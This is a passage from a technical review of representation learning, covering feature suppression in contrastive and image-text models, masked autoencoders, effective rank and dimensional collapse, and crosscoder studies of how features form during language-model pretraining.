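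In *Learning the Unlearned*, Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2024) tested feature suppression by attaching a randomly chosen handwritten digit to each CIFAR-10 photograph as a fourth channel. They compared their own method, multistage contrastive learning, with implicit feature modification and with feature dropout, which alters the input images to break the features the network already uses.

One method first trains an encoder in the usual way and clusters the images by their representations. It then trains a new encoder that compares each image only with others from the same cluster. If the first encoder relied on colour, the images in a cluster have similar colours, so the second encoder has to use other features to tell them apart. After several such stages, the method concatenates the representations from all the encoders, which keeps the features from the earlier stages.

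| Method | Trifeature shape | CIFAR-10 object | Attached digit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimCLR | 81% | 29% | 98% |
| Implicit feature modification | 99% | 11% | 99% |
| Feature dropout | 75% | 78% | 86% |
| Multistage contrastive learning | 100% | 87% | 99% |

Implicit feature modification worked well on Trifeature, where many images share each colour, but left object recognition near the 10% chance level when a digit was added to the image. Feature dropout restored object recognition but made digit recognition somewhat worse. Only the staged method did well on all three tasks.

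The staged method also trained three encoders, each for 200 passes through the data, while SimCLR trained only one, and its final representation was three times as long. Extra training alone probably doesn't explain the gain, since another baseline, which varied the temperature over 600 passes, reached only 9% accuracy on the objects. When Zhang and colleagues used just two clusters per stage, the encoders continued to favour the digits through stage 4, then switched abruptly to the objects at stage 5. Digit accuracy fell in the stage 5 encoder, as Robinson and colleagues' second theorem would predict, but stayed high in the joined representation.

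### Image-text models

CLIP matches images with captions, so the caption serves as the second view. Bleeker (2024), in *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, adapted the random-tag test to image-text pairs by adding artificial shortcuts to the images and their captions. Models trained from scratch or fine-tuned on these pairs mainly learned the shortcuts. Implicit feature modification and an added reconstruction loss each reduced the problem only partly.

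Zhang and colleagues applied staged training to CLIP itself and tested it on MMVP, a benchmark of image pairs that CLIP represents almost identically despite visible differences. Average accuracy rose from 20.0% to 32.6%, but accuracy on the direction an object faces fell from 26.7% to 6.7%. Both direction scores are multiples of one fifteenth, so the fall may amount to only three questions. The baseline was the original CLIP without the same additional training, so the new data may account for some of the average gain.

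*Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026), a paper on matching sounds with text, notes that earlier remedies change the loss or the choice of comparison images but not the dataset. In *CLIP Is Shortsighted*, Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) changed the captions instead. Long captions typically open with a sentence summarising the whole image, followed by details. The summary is often enough to identify the right image, so a model can achieve a low loss without using the details.

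They tested this on Long-CLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on long captions. Removing the summary lowered its retrieval performance by 17.1%, but that also removes information. Swapping the summary with the fourth sentence is a cleaner test because it keeps all the content, and it still lowered performance by 9.7%. Newer models have a similar weakness. When Lavoie and colleagues swapped the first two sentences of each caption, SigLIP2 lost 8.5%, more than the original CLIP did. Part of the effect comes from position rather than content, since adding the uninformative sentence "This is a photo." to the start of a caption also hurt retrieval. Their training method drops the summary, samples from the remaining sentences and shifts the text to later positions. It improved retrieval with both long and short captions and made the model less sensitive to sentence order.

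Incomplete captions, as well as suppression, cause image-text models to miss details. If a caption never mentions an object's colour, the two views don't share that information, and the loss does little to make the image encoder keep it. In *Two Effects, One Trigger*, Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) isolated this cause with synthetic digits that varied in colour, size and thickness. They held the images fixed and changed only how many of these attributes the captions named. The encoders were biased towards the object over its attributes because the captions contained less information than the images, and richer captions reduced this bias.

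We can rarely separate the two causes in ordinary photographs. *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026) found that the ten categories CLIP recognised worst were mostly inconspicuous objects that appear beside more prominent ones. This pattern resembles the small digit next to a large one, but people writing captions also tend to leave out inconspicuous objects, so it could arise without any suppression.

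### When reconstruction favours the wrong detail

A variational autoencoder resists the random tag because it has to rebuild the whole picture, but this also makes it use capacity on details that matter little for recognition. The main evidence is a projection experiment by Balestriero and LeCun. Their classifier did better on the low-variance pixel directions that explain 20% of the variation between photographs than on the high-variance ones that explain 90%. They filtered both the training and the test images, so the classifier never saw the missing directions. The low-variance set probably contained far more directions, since a few directions account for most of the variance in photographs. The experiment therefore shows that explained variance is a poor guide to what a classifier needs, but not that each low-variance direction is more useful than each high-variance one.

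Balestriero and LeCun found that autoencoders learn the high-variance directions first and the others exponentially more slowly, which may explain why masked autoencoders keep improving long after their reconstructions look good. They also found that reconstruction error alone doesn't determine how useful the features are. They trained pairs of autoencoders on ten ImageNet classes, adding a classification loss to one autoencoder in each pair. Networks with the same reconstruction error ranged from about 50% to almost 90% in classification accuracy. Robinson and colleagues likewise found that very different representations can achieve the same loss.

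Hiding part of the input changes what the loss rewards. Medina Moreira, Bardone and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Hidden Advantage of Mask Resampling*, analysed a linear autoencoder with a single hidden unit. Let Σ be the table of variances and covariances between pixels, and let *r* be the direction that the unit encodes. The part of the loss that rewards encoding *r* is

without masking: *r*ᵀΣ*r*

with masking: *ρ*(1 − *ρ*) *r*ᵀ(Σ − diag Σ)*r*,

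where *ρ* is the share of pixels hidden and diag Σ contains only the variances. Masking removes the variances from the reward because a hidden pixel cannot help to predict itself.

For example, take three pixels. The first two each have variance 2 and share a signal, so their covariance is 1. The third is pure noise with variance 4. Without masking, encoding the noisy pixel reduces the squared reconstruction error by 4, while encoding the sum of the first two, scaled to length 1, reduces it by only 3. When half the pixels are hidden and the network has to predict them, encoding the noisy pixel doesn't reduce the error at all, while encoding the shared signal reduces it by 0.25. Medina Moreira and colleagues proved that, for certain kinds of uneven noise, masked training recovers the shared signal given enough examples per pixel, while ordinary linear reconstruction misses it no matter how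 many examples per pixel there are.

The type of corruption also matters. Balestriero and LeCun proved that adding Gaussian noise to the input of a linear autoencoder does nothing for later tasks, whereas masking can help. They cite masked autoencoders, whose ImageNet accuracy rises from about 50% without masking to 74% with it. The best patch size varied by dataset, however, and on images of Arabic digits, masking patches larger than a single pixel made the features less suited to classification. *From Linearity to Non-Linearity* (2025) helps explain this sensitivity. In a linear model, masking adds a penalty to the reconstruction loss. The share of hidden patches sets the penalty's strength, and the patch size determines which pixels it ties together.

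Drawing new masks during training can also reduce the number of examples a network needs. Medina Moreira and colleagues calculate that when the shared signal is weak and half the pixels are hidden, a network with one fixed mask per example needs twice as many examples as one with new masks. In a small BERT model, new masks raised the average score on eight language tasks from 62.7 to 66.4. But masking favors anything that is predictable from its surroundings, whether or not it is useful. A patch of grass helps to predict the grass next to it, so training still pushes a masked autoencoder to encode the background.

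Whether high-variance detail is a distraction also depends on the task. In *Handwritten Text Recognition Lives in the High-Pixel Variance Subspace*, Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza (2026) repeated the projection experiment on lines of handwriting in five languages and found the reverse. The high-variance directions preserved legible text, while a recognition model trained on the low-variance directions failed almost completely. Most of the pixel variation in a handwritten line comes from the contrast between ink and paper, which the model needs to read the text.

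Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza pretrained six networks of the same size on handwriting, froze them and trained a small recurrent network to transcribe text from their features. The masked autoencoder had the lowest character error rate, at 5.5%. I-JEPA, which predicts the representations of hidden regions instead of their pixels, reached 14.7%, and the contrastive method MoCo-v3 reached 19.2%. When a linear probe at each position replaced the recurrent network, the masked autoencoder's error rose to about 11% and MoCo-v3's to 78%. MoCo-v3 had therefore kept much more information about the characters than the linear probe could read. The study covered only one network size, one training run per method and Latin scripts, but the masked autoencoder outperformed both I-JEPA and MoCo-v3 on all six collections of handwriting.

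## Effective rank: how many directions the features occupy

Variance is a poor guide to which directions a task needs, both in pixel space and inside a network. A hidden representation varies widely from input to input along some directions and hardly at all along others. Researchers often summarise this pattern in one number, the effective rank, and many treat a fall in it as a sign that the network has lost information.

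### From covariance to effective rank

Let *h*₁, …, *h*ₙ be the representations of *n* inputs, each a list of *d* numbers, and let *h̄* be their average. The covariance matrix

*C* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ (*h*ᵢ − *h̄*)(*h*ᵢ − *h̄*)ᵀ

lists the variance of every unit and the covariance of every pair of units. Its eigenvectors are *d* perpendicular directions along which the representations are uncorrelated, and the eigenvalue *λ*ₖ is the variance along the *k*-th of them. Dividing each eigenvalue by their sum gives that direction's share of the variance, *p*ₖ. The effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

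effective rank = exp(−Σₖ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ).

Suppose a representation has four dimensions. If each direction has a quarter of the variance, the entropy is ln 4 and the effective rank is 4. If the shares are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is about 0.168 and the effective rank is about 1.18. The ordinary rank, which counts every direction with any variance, is 4 in both cases. The three low-variance directions can still hold information when the effective rank is 1.18. If each of them encodes a factor without noise, a linear probe can read that factor perfectly by giving it a weight about ten times as large as it would need in the high-variance direction.

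Two different formulas have similar names. *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) applies the entropy formula to the singular values of the representations without first subtracting the average representation. For centred data, these singular values are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues, so a dominant direction gets less weight. In the second example, RankMe would be about 2.2 instead of 1.18.

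The gap can be far larger in a real network. Wang (2026), in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, measured a middle layer of the pretrained language model Qwen3-0.6B, where one direction held 99.5% of the variance. The effective rank was 1.06 out of a possible 1,024, while RankMe was 120. Rescaling every token's vector to a standard length raised the effective rank to 309. Nothing was wrong with the model, so an effective rank near 1 does not by itself indicate damage. Values are comparable only if researchers computed them the same way.

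### Dimensional collapse in contrastive learning

Representations trained with a contrastive loss can fail to spread over every available direction, even though the loss pushes different images apart. In *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021) trained SimCLR on ImageNet and found that some eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of its 128 projector outputs were practically zero. This is dimensional collapse, in which different images still get different vectors, but the vectors lie in a smaller subspace.

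Jing and colleagues derived two causes, using linear networks trained by gradient descent in very small steps. The first is strong augmentation. In a one-layer network with weights *W*, the weights change at the rate *WX*, where

*X* = (variation between images) − (variation between two views of one image),

and both terms are weighted covariance matrices. If *X* stays fixed, the weights along an eigenvector of *X* with eigenvalue *μ* get multiplied by exp(*μt*) after time *t*. Say that images vary by 1 along some direction and views of the same image vary by 1.5. Then *μ* is −0.5, and after 10 units of time the weights have shrunk to 0.7% of their original size. This is the invariance that engineers ask for when they choose the alterations, and it appears in the covariance as a missing direction.

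The second cause operates even when views vary less than images in every direction. In a network with two linear layers, training aligns the layers so that each singular value *σ*₁ of the first pairs up with a singular value *σ*₂ of the second. The pair then grows according to

d*σ*₁/d*t* = *m* *σ*₁*σ*₂²,  d*σ*₂/d*t* = *m* *σ*₂*σ*₁²,

where *m* is the amount by which images vary more than views along that direction. With the same *m*, a pair of singular values at 1 grows a thousand times as fast as a pair at 0.1. Directions that start small are left behind, a bias towards low-rank solutions that nobody put into the loss.

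The two causes affect what the network keeps in different ways. Strong augmentation shrinks a direction towards zero. The low-rank bias can affect a factor that both views share, so it is closer to suppression than to invariance. In these equations, however, it only slows the direction's growth, and the factor remains in the output with low variance.

The projector changes where the collapse happens. When Jing and colleagues trained SimCLR, the backbone's 2,048-dimensional output collapsed without a projector but not with one.

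| Training method | Linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet |
| --- | --- |
| SimCLR, no projector | 51.5% |
| SimCLR, linear projector | 61.1% |
| SimCLR, two-layer nonlinear projector | 66.5% |
| DirectCLR, no projector | 62.7% |

Jing and colleagues' own method, DirectCLR, applies the loss to only a fixed part of the backbone's output. The remaining units still carry useful information because the backbone's residual connections pass it to them from earlier layers. This simple method outperforms a trained linear projector, which supports the idea that a projector helps because the collapse happens there instead of in the backbone. Jing and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't fully explain why a nonlinear projector works even better.

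Later work on SimCLR fits this account. Manna, Mandal and colleagues analysed the last few layers as linear maps in *On the Role of the Projector in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) and concluded that most of the rank reduction happens in the final layer before the loss. *Toward a Geometrical Understanding of Self-supervised Contrastive Learning* (2022) links the projector's collapse to the strength and number of data augmentations.

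### What RankMe predicts about later tasks

A linear probe cannot produce an output with more independent dimensions than its input, so a collapsed representation limits what the probe can compute. Garrido and colleagues based RankMe on this argument. They trained 110 networks with five view-matching methods, measured RankMe on the projector's output, and tested the networks on 11 datasets. Within each method, networks with a higher RankMe were generally more accurate. Choosing training settings by RankMe instead of by labels lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than half a point on average.

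Garrido and colleagues say that a high rank is necessary but not sufficient for good performance, and they warn against using it to compare different methods. The results in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen, 2026) support this warning. They computed RankMe for 260 vision models of many kinds, using the backbone's output because public releases rarely include the projector. RankMe's rank correlation with linear-probe accuracy ranged from 0.09 to 0.46 across six datasets. After they divided RankMe by the number of units, the correlation was about zero or negative on every dataset, which suggests that RankMe partly reflected network width.

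Intrinsic dimension predicted accuracy more reliably, with correlations between −0.18 and −0.76. Models with a lower intrinsic dimension tended to be more accurate, although this also depended on the architecture and the training objective. Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the surface where the representations lie, even if that surface is curved. Doimo estimates it from the distances between each point and its nearest neighbours. If a network represents orientation as a circle, the circle occupies two directions equally, so its effective rank is 2, but one angle locates any point on it, so its intrinsic dimension is 1.

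RankMe can also mislead within a single training run. Kakati (2026), in *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, trained small view-matching networks on synthetic images generated from three known factors. Both views of an image shared all three factors, so the loss did not favor discarding any of them. In nine of ten runs with the default settings, the factors became easier to recover with linear probes and then abruptly harder, while the training loss kept falling and RankMe rose. The networks had made one combination of the factors harder to recover but kept the others. Nonlinear probes showed the drop as well. In every run that declined, the checkpoint with the highest RankMe came after the decline had begun, and choosing it lowered *r*² by a median of 0.21.

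Kakati used one image generator and a simplified training method, so the result doesn't show how common such declines are. But it does show that effective rank can rise while a network loses some of what it has learned. This is possible because effective rank depends on how evenly the variance is spread across directions, not on what those directions encode.

### Three phases of language-model pretraining

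In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tracked the effective rank of language models throughout training. They used public checkpoints of OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion. At each checkpoint, they ran 15,000 passages of web text through the model and took the last layer's representation of each passage's last token. They call their measure RankMe but define it on the eigenvalues of the covariance, so it is the effective rank defined above.

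The training loss fell almost steadily, while the effective rank fell, rose and fell again. The first fall came during warm-up, the short period when the learning rate gradually increases. Representations collapsed onto a few dominant directions, and early checkpoints produced repetitive text that had little to do with the prompt. The effective rank then grew two- to threefold in what Li and colleagues call the entropy-seeking phase. In the third, compression-seeking phase, variance concentrated in the leading directions again. The pattern held for different text datasets, sample sizes and passage lengths, and also appeared in intermediate layers. It can have more than three phases, since OLMo-2 7B showed signs of further expansion and compression late in training.

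Li and colleagues compared Pythia's predictions with those of a simple counting model to find out what Pythia was learning in each phase. To predict each token, the counting model finds the longest run of preceding tokens that occurs in the training data and uses what followed it there. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, 89% of these runs were five tokens or shorter. Agreement between the two models, measured as a rank correlation of the probabilities they gave to the answers, rose during the expansion, peaked near its end, and then levelled off or declined slightly.

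Accuracy on TriviaQA rose sharply at about the time this agreement levelled off, so most of the improvement came during the compression. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved throughout both phases. Li and colleagues conclude that models learn short word sequences during the expansion and learn to combine information over longer contexts during the compression. The first claim is better supported. A trivia question is longer than five tokens but still short, and answering it also requires knowing the fact, so the late improvement could reflect facts learned as well as better use of context.

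Effective rank also correlated negatively with SciQ accuracy across the checkpoints of each model (−0.62 to −0.89), whereas Garrido and colleagues found a positive correlation in vision. But successive checkpoints of one run are not independent observations, and any quantity that falls late in training will correlate negatively with an accuracy that keeps rising. Li and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational.

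Training settings can also affect effective rank. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small language models and studied the effective rank of the matrix that turns the last representation into a score for each token. Larger batches and stronger weight decay raised this rank without reliably improving the model. The effective rank of the last-layer representations varied less and did not reliably predict performance either.

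### A toy model of expansion and compression

Li and colleagues reproduced the sequence in a toy model with a linear feature layer, a linear classifier, and the same kind of loss as a language model. In this model, gradient descent learns frequent classes before rare ones. Each singular value also grows at a rate proportional to its current size, which is a milder version of the rule that Jing and colleagues derived for contrastive learning.

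Training first separates the frequent classes. The features then expand as predictions for those classes become more confident, which raises the effective rank. The rare classes separate last. Because the representation has fewer dimensions than there are classes, the rare ones have to reuse directions already occupied. The largest direction gains the most, and the effective rank falls.

When the model had equally common classes, or nearly as many dimensions as classes, the compression never occurred and the effective rank kept growing. Replacing the loss with squared error also removed the compression. Real language models meet the first two conditions for compression, since some tokens are far more common than others and the vocabulary is much larger than the number of dimensions in the representation. The derivation assumes linear features and examples that don't interfere with each other,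 so the mechanism is plausible for transformers but not established.

In the toy model, the effective rank falls because one direction outgrows another, so it can fall even if no direction shrinks. Suppose four directions each start with a variance of 1, and training raises the first to 10 and the other three to 2. The effective rank drops from 4 to about 2.9, although the variance in every direction has at least doubled.

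### Geometry after pretraining

After pretraining, whether the effective rank rose or fell depended on the kind of training. Li and colleagues examined Tülu 3.1, whose developers trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 further in three stages. The effective rank rose steadily during supervised fine-tuning on example answers and rose again during preference tuning, which trains the model to favour the better of two answers. It then fell steadily during reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

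Li and colleagues connect the contraction to a narrower range of solutions. They counted a competition mathematics problem as solved if at least one of several attempts was correct. With 16 attempts per problem, the model trained with reinforcement learning did better than its predecessor, but with 256 it did worse. This is consistent with reinforcement learning making some existing solutions more likely and others rarer. The three training stages used different data and always ran in the same order, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the objective.

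They link the expansion under supervised tuning to memorising the examples. To test this, they fine-tuned successive checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B on one set of conversations. Later checkpoints did better on new conversations from the same set, but their loss on a different set levelled off or rose slightly. The experiment varied the amount of pretraining rather than the expansion during tuning, so it supports the link only indirectly.

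Fine-tuning that damages a model can raise or lower its effective rank. In a more extreme case of memorisation, Wang fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B on eight examples, repeated many times. The model's loss on new text ended 75% higher than that of a normally tuned copy, and its effective rank was almost twice as high (329 against 175). In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026), a language model fine-tuned on time series got worse at predicting text, while its effective rank on text fell from about 165 to 25.

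### Removing the largest directions

Li and colleagues tested whether a model needs its low-variance directions by deleting either the directions with the largest variance or all the others, then measuring accuracy on SciQ. Each question has four options, so guessing gives an accuracy of about 0.25.

| Directions available | Pythia-1B | OLMo-2 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.838 | 0.970 |
| All except the 10 largest | 0.849 | 0.966 |
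| Only the 10 largest | 0.225 | 0.155 |
| All except the 50 largest | 0.835 | 0.970 |
| Only the 50 largest | 0.318 | 0.308 |

Pythia-1B did slightly better on this task without its ten largest directions, and no better than chance with only those ten. The other four models tested showed the same pattern. For this task, the models did not need the directions that dominate the effective rank, and they depended on smaller ones that a summary of the main components would leave out.

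As in the projection experiment on photographs, though, the two sets of directions differ greatly in size. Pythia-1B's representation has 2,048 dimensions, so removing the ten largest leaves 2,038. A fairer comparison would keep ten directions from the middle of the variance ranking. The model also was not trained on such truncated representations, so some of the drop may come from their unfamiliarity. Even with these caveats, the results contradict the claim that low-variance directions are unimportant, because removing the largest directions caused almost no drop.

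*How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) reports that the effective rank in Pythia models falls in the middle layers and rises again in the late ones. Reducing the representation to a few directions near the low point disrupted the structure that later layers use to compare candidate answers, so the smaller directions still mattered there.

Compression can also reflect repetition among units. In the wide networks that Doimo studied, many units carried copies of the same information. If 100 units carried noiseless copies of five signals, they would occupy at most five directions, and deleting 95 of them would lose no information as long as one copy of each signal remained.

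A fall in effective rank means the features have lost information only if the variance along some direction drops to zero, or so low that noise or rounding hides it, and no other direction carries the same information. Effective rank alone does not show whether these conditions hold. Probing for the same factors at successive checkpoints, as Kakati did, gives more direct evidence.

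## How features form and fade during language-model pretraining

A probe can track a factor across checkpoints, but only if researchers have thought to test for it. To learn which features a language model acquires and which it keeps, researchers also need to discover features directly from its representations and recognise the same feature at different checkpoints, even if its direction has changed.

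### One sparse code for every checkpoint

A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary, a long list of directions, and rebuilds each representation by adding a few of them together. Researchers could train one on each checkpoint, but nothing would link an entry in one dictionary to an entry in the next. The crosscoder avoids this problem. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* and used it to compare layers and models. Others have since applied it to checkpoints.

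Researchers first run the same text through every checkpoint and record *a*ₜ(*x*), the representation that one layer of checkpoint *t* produces for token *x*. An encoder combines these representations into a single list of feature activations:

*f*(*x*) = ReLU( Σₜ *E*ₜ *a*ₜ(*x*) + *b* ),

where *E*ₜ is a learned matrix for checkpoint *t*, *b* is a learned offset, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. This list is the sparse code, and all the checkpoints share it. Each checkpoint then has its own decoder, which rebuilds that checkpoint's representation:

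*â*ₜ(*x*) = Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(*x*) *d*ᵢₜ + *c*ₜ.

Here *d*ᵢₜ is the direction of feature *i* at checkpoint *t*, and *c*ₜ is another offset. Training minimises

Σₜ ‖*a*ₜ(*x*) − *â*ₜ(*x*)‖² + *λ* Σₜ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(*x*) ‖*d*ᵢₜ‖.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which discourages using many features at once, and *λ* sets its weight.

A feature's decoder norm, ‖*d*ᵢₜ‖, is the length of its direction. Suppose a feature fires on plural nouns, and the model has no trace of it before step 1,000. A long direction at step 500 would add something to the rebuilt representation that the real one lacks, raising both the error and the penalty. Training therefore shrinks the norm at step 500 almost to zero. A plot of the norm across checkpoints shows when the feature grows and fades.

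The penalty adds up the norms instead of taking the square root of the sum of their squares. If a feature has a norm of 1 at one checkpoint, a stray norm of 0.1 at another raises the sum by 10% but the square root by only 0.5%, so a penalty based on the square root would do little to remove it.

The crosscoder counts a feature as the same at two checkpoints if it fires on the same inputs, even if its direction has rotated. But because the checkpoints share one code, the crosscoder would have to represent a detector that gradually broadens, say from cats to all animals, as one feature fading while another rises. A feature's norm measures how much it adds to the representation, so a low-variance feature can have a small norm and still be readable.

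Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) compared features' decoder norms with linear probe errors in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*. For each feature from a small crosscoder, they trained a probe on each checkpoint to predict whether the feature fires. The correlation between a feature's probe error and its decoder norm averaged −0.87, so the norm is a reasonable guide to linear readability.

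### Two phases of pretraining

Ge and colleagues trained their main crosscoders on a middle layer of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using 32 checkpoints of each. Most features followed one of two patterns. Some existed in the network's random starting weights, weakened and recovered around step 128, and then slowly decayed. The others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000 and peaked at various later times.

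Most features that emerged during training lasted, keeping a norm above 0.3 in over 60% of the checkpoints. That is close to the maximum for a feature that forms at step 1,000, because only 21 of the 32 checkpoints (66%) come from that step or later.

The features' directions were less stable. Around step 1,000, most features turned nearly at right angles to their earlier directions, and afterwards they rotated more slowly. A probe trained at step 500 would probably fail at step 5,000, even if the model had kept the feature throughout.

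Simple features tended to come first. Features that respond to the previous token appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which respond when a token has occurred before and help predict what followed it last time, appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. The trend was weaker across 100 randomly chosen emergent features. A language model rated the complexity of each one, and the ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with the time the feature peaked, which accounts for only about a tenth of the variation.

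Some features formed abruptly and others gradually. In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) used sparse autoencoders and reported clear thresholds in training time and model size at which features emerge.

The training loss falls fastest before step 1,000, when few lasting features have formed. Ge and colleagues propose that during this period the model is learning how often each token occurs and which tokens follow which. Its predictions soon matched both sets of frequencies, and its loss approached the lowest achievable using these frequencies alone. They call this the statistical learning phase and the period after it the feature learning phase. Around the boundary between the two phases, the features' total share of the available dimensions fell and then rose, somewhat like the early collapse and expansion that Li and colleagues found in effective rank.

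The claim that features come second depends partly on the method. The crosscoder's penalty discourages features that fire often, such as a direction for token frequency, which would be active on nearly every token. Linear probes find such a direction early. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, trained probes to predict token frequency from the layers of Pythia-1B. The probe's score rose fastest between steps 32 and 64 in five of the 14 layers where they could date the rise.

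Ge and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the features. One test used sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", where the verb must agree with a noun several words back. To estimate how much each feature contributes to the model's preference for the right verb, they took the difference in the feature's activation between the sentence and a version with a singular subject, and multiplied it by the gradient of that preference. They then removed either the features with the highest estimates or all the others. Across checkpoints, a few tens of features were enough to destroy the preference or to restore it.

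Features for plural nouns appeared before features for the phrase between the noun and the verb. Three features that mark this phrase or its end were each the largest contributor at different points in training, so a model can keep a skill while replacing the features that support it.

### From word fragments to grammar

Feature replacement continues after a skill has stopped improving. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) followed the features behind subject–verb agreement in Pythia-1B by training a crosscoder with 16,384 features on the model's middle layer at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens of training. The model chose the right verb about half the time after 128 million tokens and more than 90% of the time after 4 billion, and then barely improved.

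They also measured each feature's influence on the choice of verb. Let

*m* = log *p*(wrong verb) − log *p*(right verb).

A feature's indirect effect is the change in *m* when its activation is set to zero. Bayazit and colleagues estimated this change from gradients. The relative indirect effect is the size of the effect at one checkpoint divided by the sum of its sizes at all three, so each row of the table should add up to 1, apart from rounding.

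| What the feature detects | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The fragment "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The fragment "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Detectors for particular fragments generally lost influence, while detectors for grammatical classes gained it. Many of the gains came after 4 billion tokens, when accuracy had already levelled off. The detector for the fragment "man" was an exception, since its influence almost vanished and then returned. A similar shift occurred in OLMo-1B over 3 trillion tokens. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, the most influential features for different languages overlapped more by the end of training, mainly among languages written in Latin script.

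The evidence is weakest for the last checkpoint. Bayazit and colleagues measured how much the model's loss rises when the crosscoder's reconstruction replaces the real activations, and describe the increase as mostly below 0.2. For these three checkpoints, it was 0.03, 0.16 and 0.54. The crosscoder therefore misses more at 286 billion tokens, where the abstract detectors are strongest, than at the other two checkpoints, and it may miss other influential features there. People also used some judgement in naming the features, based on the passages that activated them most. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that features exclusive to one model tend to fire often and on unrelated things, so interpreting a feature specific to one checkpoint requires extra care.

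Bayazit and colleagues tested their estimates of features' influence, the relative indirect effects, by switching off influential features one at a time in crosscoders for pairs of Pythia checkpoints. The estimates closely matched the results, with rank correlations of at least 0.92 on three kinds of sentence. Relative decoder norms matched less reliably, with correlations between 0.32 and 0.94. A feature's norm is thus better evidence that the feature is present than that the model uses it for a particular task.

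### The output layer develops on its own schedule

Accuracy can also lag behind the hidden features, because the layer that turns them into predictions is still learning too. This output layer has a vector *w* for each token in the vocabulary, and the token's score is the dot product *h*·*w*, where *h* is the final hidden state. Between two checkpoints, the score changes by

Δ*h*·*w* + *h*·Δ*w* + Δ*h*·Δ*w*.

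A better answer can therefore come from a change in the hidden state, a change in the output layer, or both.

In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) fitted crosscoders directly to the output vectors, which requires no text. In Pythia models of three sizes, the output layer's features changed most between steps 512 and 1,600, roughly 0.4% to 1.1% into training. In Pythia-160M, probes on the output vectors for 35 word categories, such as animal nouns, improved from chance to a median accuracy of 87%. For 33 of the categories, the largest gain came between steps 128 and 1,000.

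Nearly all of the apparent fading of early features in Pythia-1B's output layer depends on checkpoints close to the random starting weights. He and colleagues found that 24% of features peaked early and then decayed, but the share fell to 0.02% when they fitted a crosscoder only to checkpoints from step 256 onwards. The fading is therefore poor evidence that models discard features they have learned from text.

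The researchers trained probes to predict from the final hidden state whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural. In Pythia-6.9B, the probe was almost perfect by step 512, while the model's choice of verb was still at chance. Replacing the output layer with one from any other intermediate checkpoint did not improve that choice.

The result for Pythia-1B was less clear. At step 1,000, the model chose the right verb in 80.0% of simple sentences with its own output layer and in 92.5% with the output layer from the end of training. But accuracy fell to 56.6% when He and colleagues first rotated the later output layer to match the earlier one as closely as possible.

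Their strongest evidence comes from training small models of 31 million parameters that differed only in the output layer's learning rate. The median output feature peaked at step 128 with a quarter of the usual rate, step 64 with the usual rate, and step 32 with four times the usual rate. The faster the output layer learned, the sooner the model's predictions caught up with what a probe could read from its hidden states. Final losses differed by no more than 0.06.

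The researchers ran each setting only once, and the output layer holds about 42% of the parameters in these models, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B. Still, the experiment shows that a training setting can change when a skill appears in a model's answers, even if it has little effect on the finished model.

### Concept Energy

Probes and crosscoders show what a model has learned at each checkpoint. Wang and colleagues instead used a quantity they call Concept Energy to measure how strongly the training loss responds to a concept's directions.

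Let *g* be the gradient of the next-token loss with respect to a representation. Let *U* contain *k* perpendicular directions, taken from the weights of a linear probe for the concept, in a layer with *d* dimensions. The concept's share of the squared gradient is

*π* = Σ ‖*U*ᵀ*g*‖² / Σ ‖*g*‖²,

where both sums run over the same sample of tokens. A random subspace of the same size would hold a share of *k*/*d* on average, so the score is

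engagement = log₂ [ *π* / (*k*/*d*) ].

For example, 16 random directions out of 2,048 would hold about 0.78% of the squared gradient. If a concept's 16 directions hold 3.1%, four times as much, their engagement is log₂ 4 = 2. The researchers then compute the same score for a control probe, trained on random labels for each word as in the selectivity test, and subtract it:

Concept Energy = engagement(concept) − engagement(control).

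If the control scored 0.5, the Concept Energy in the example would be 1.5.

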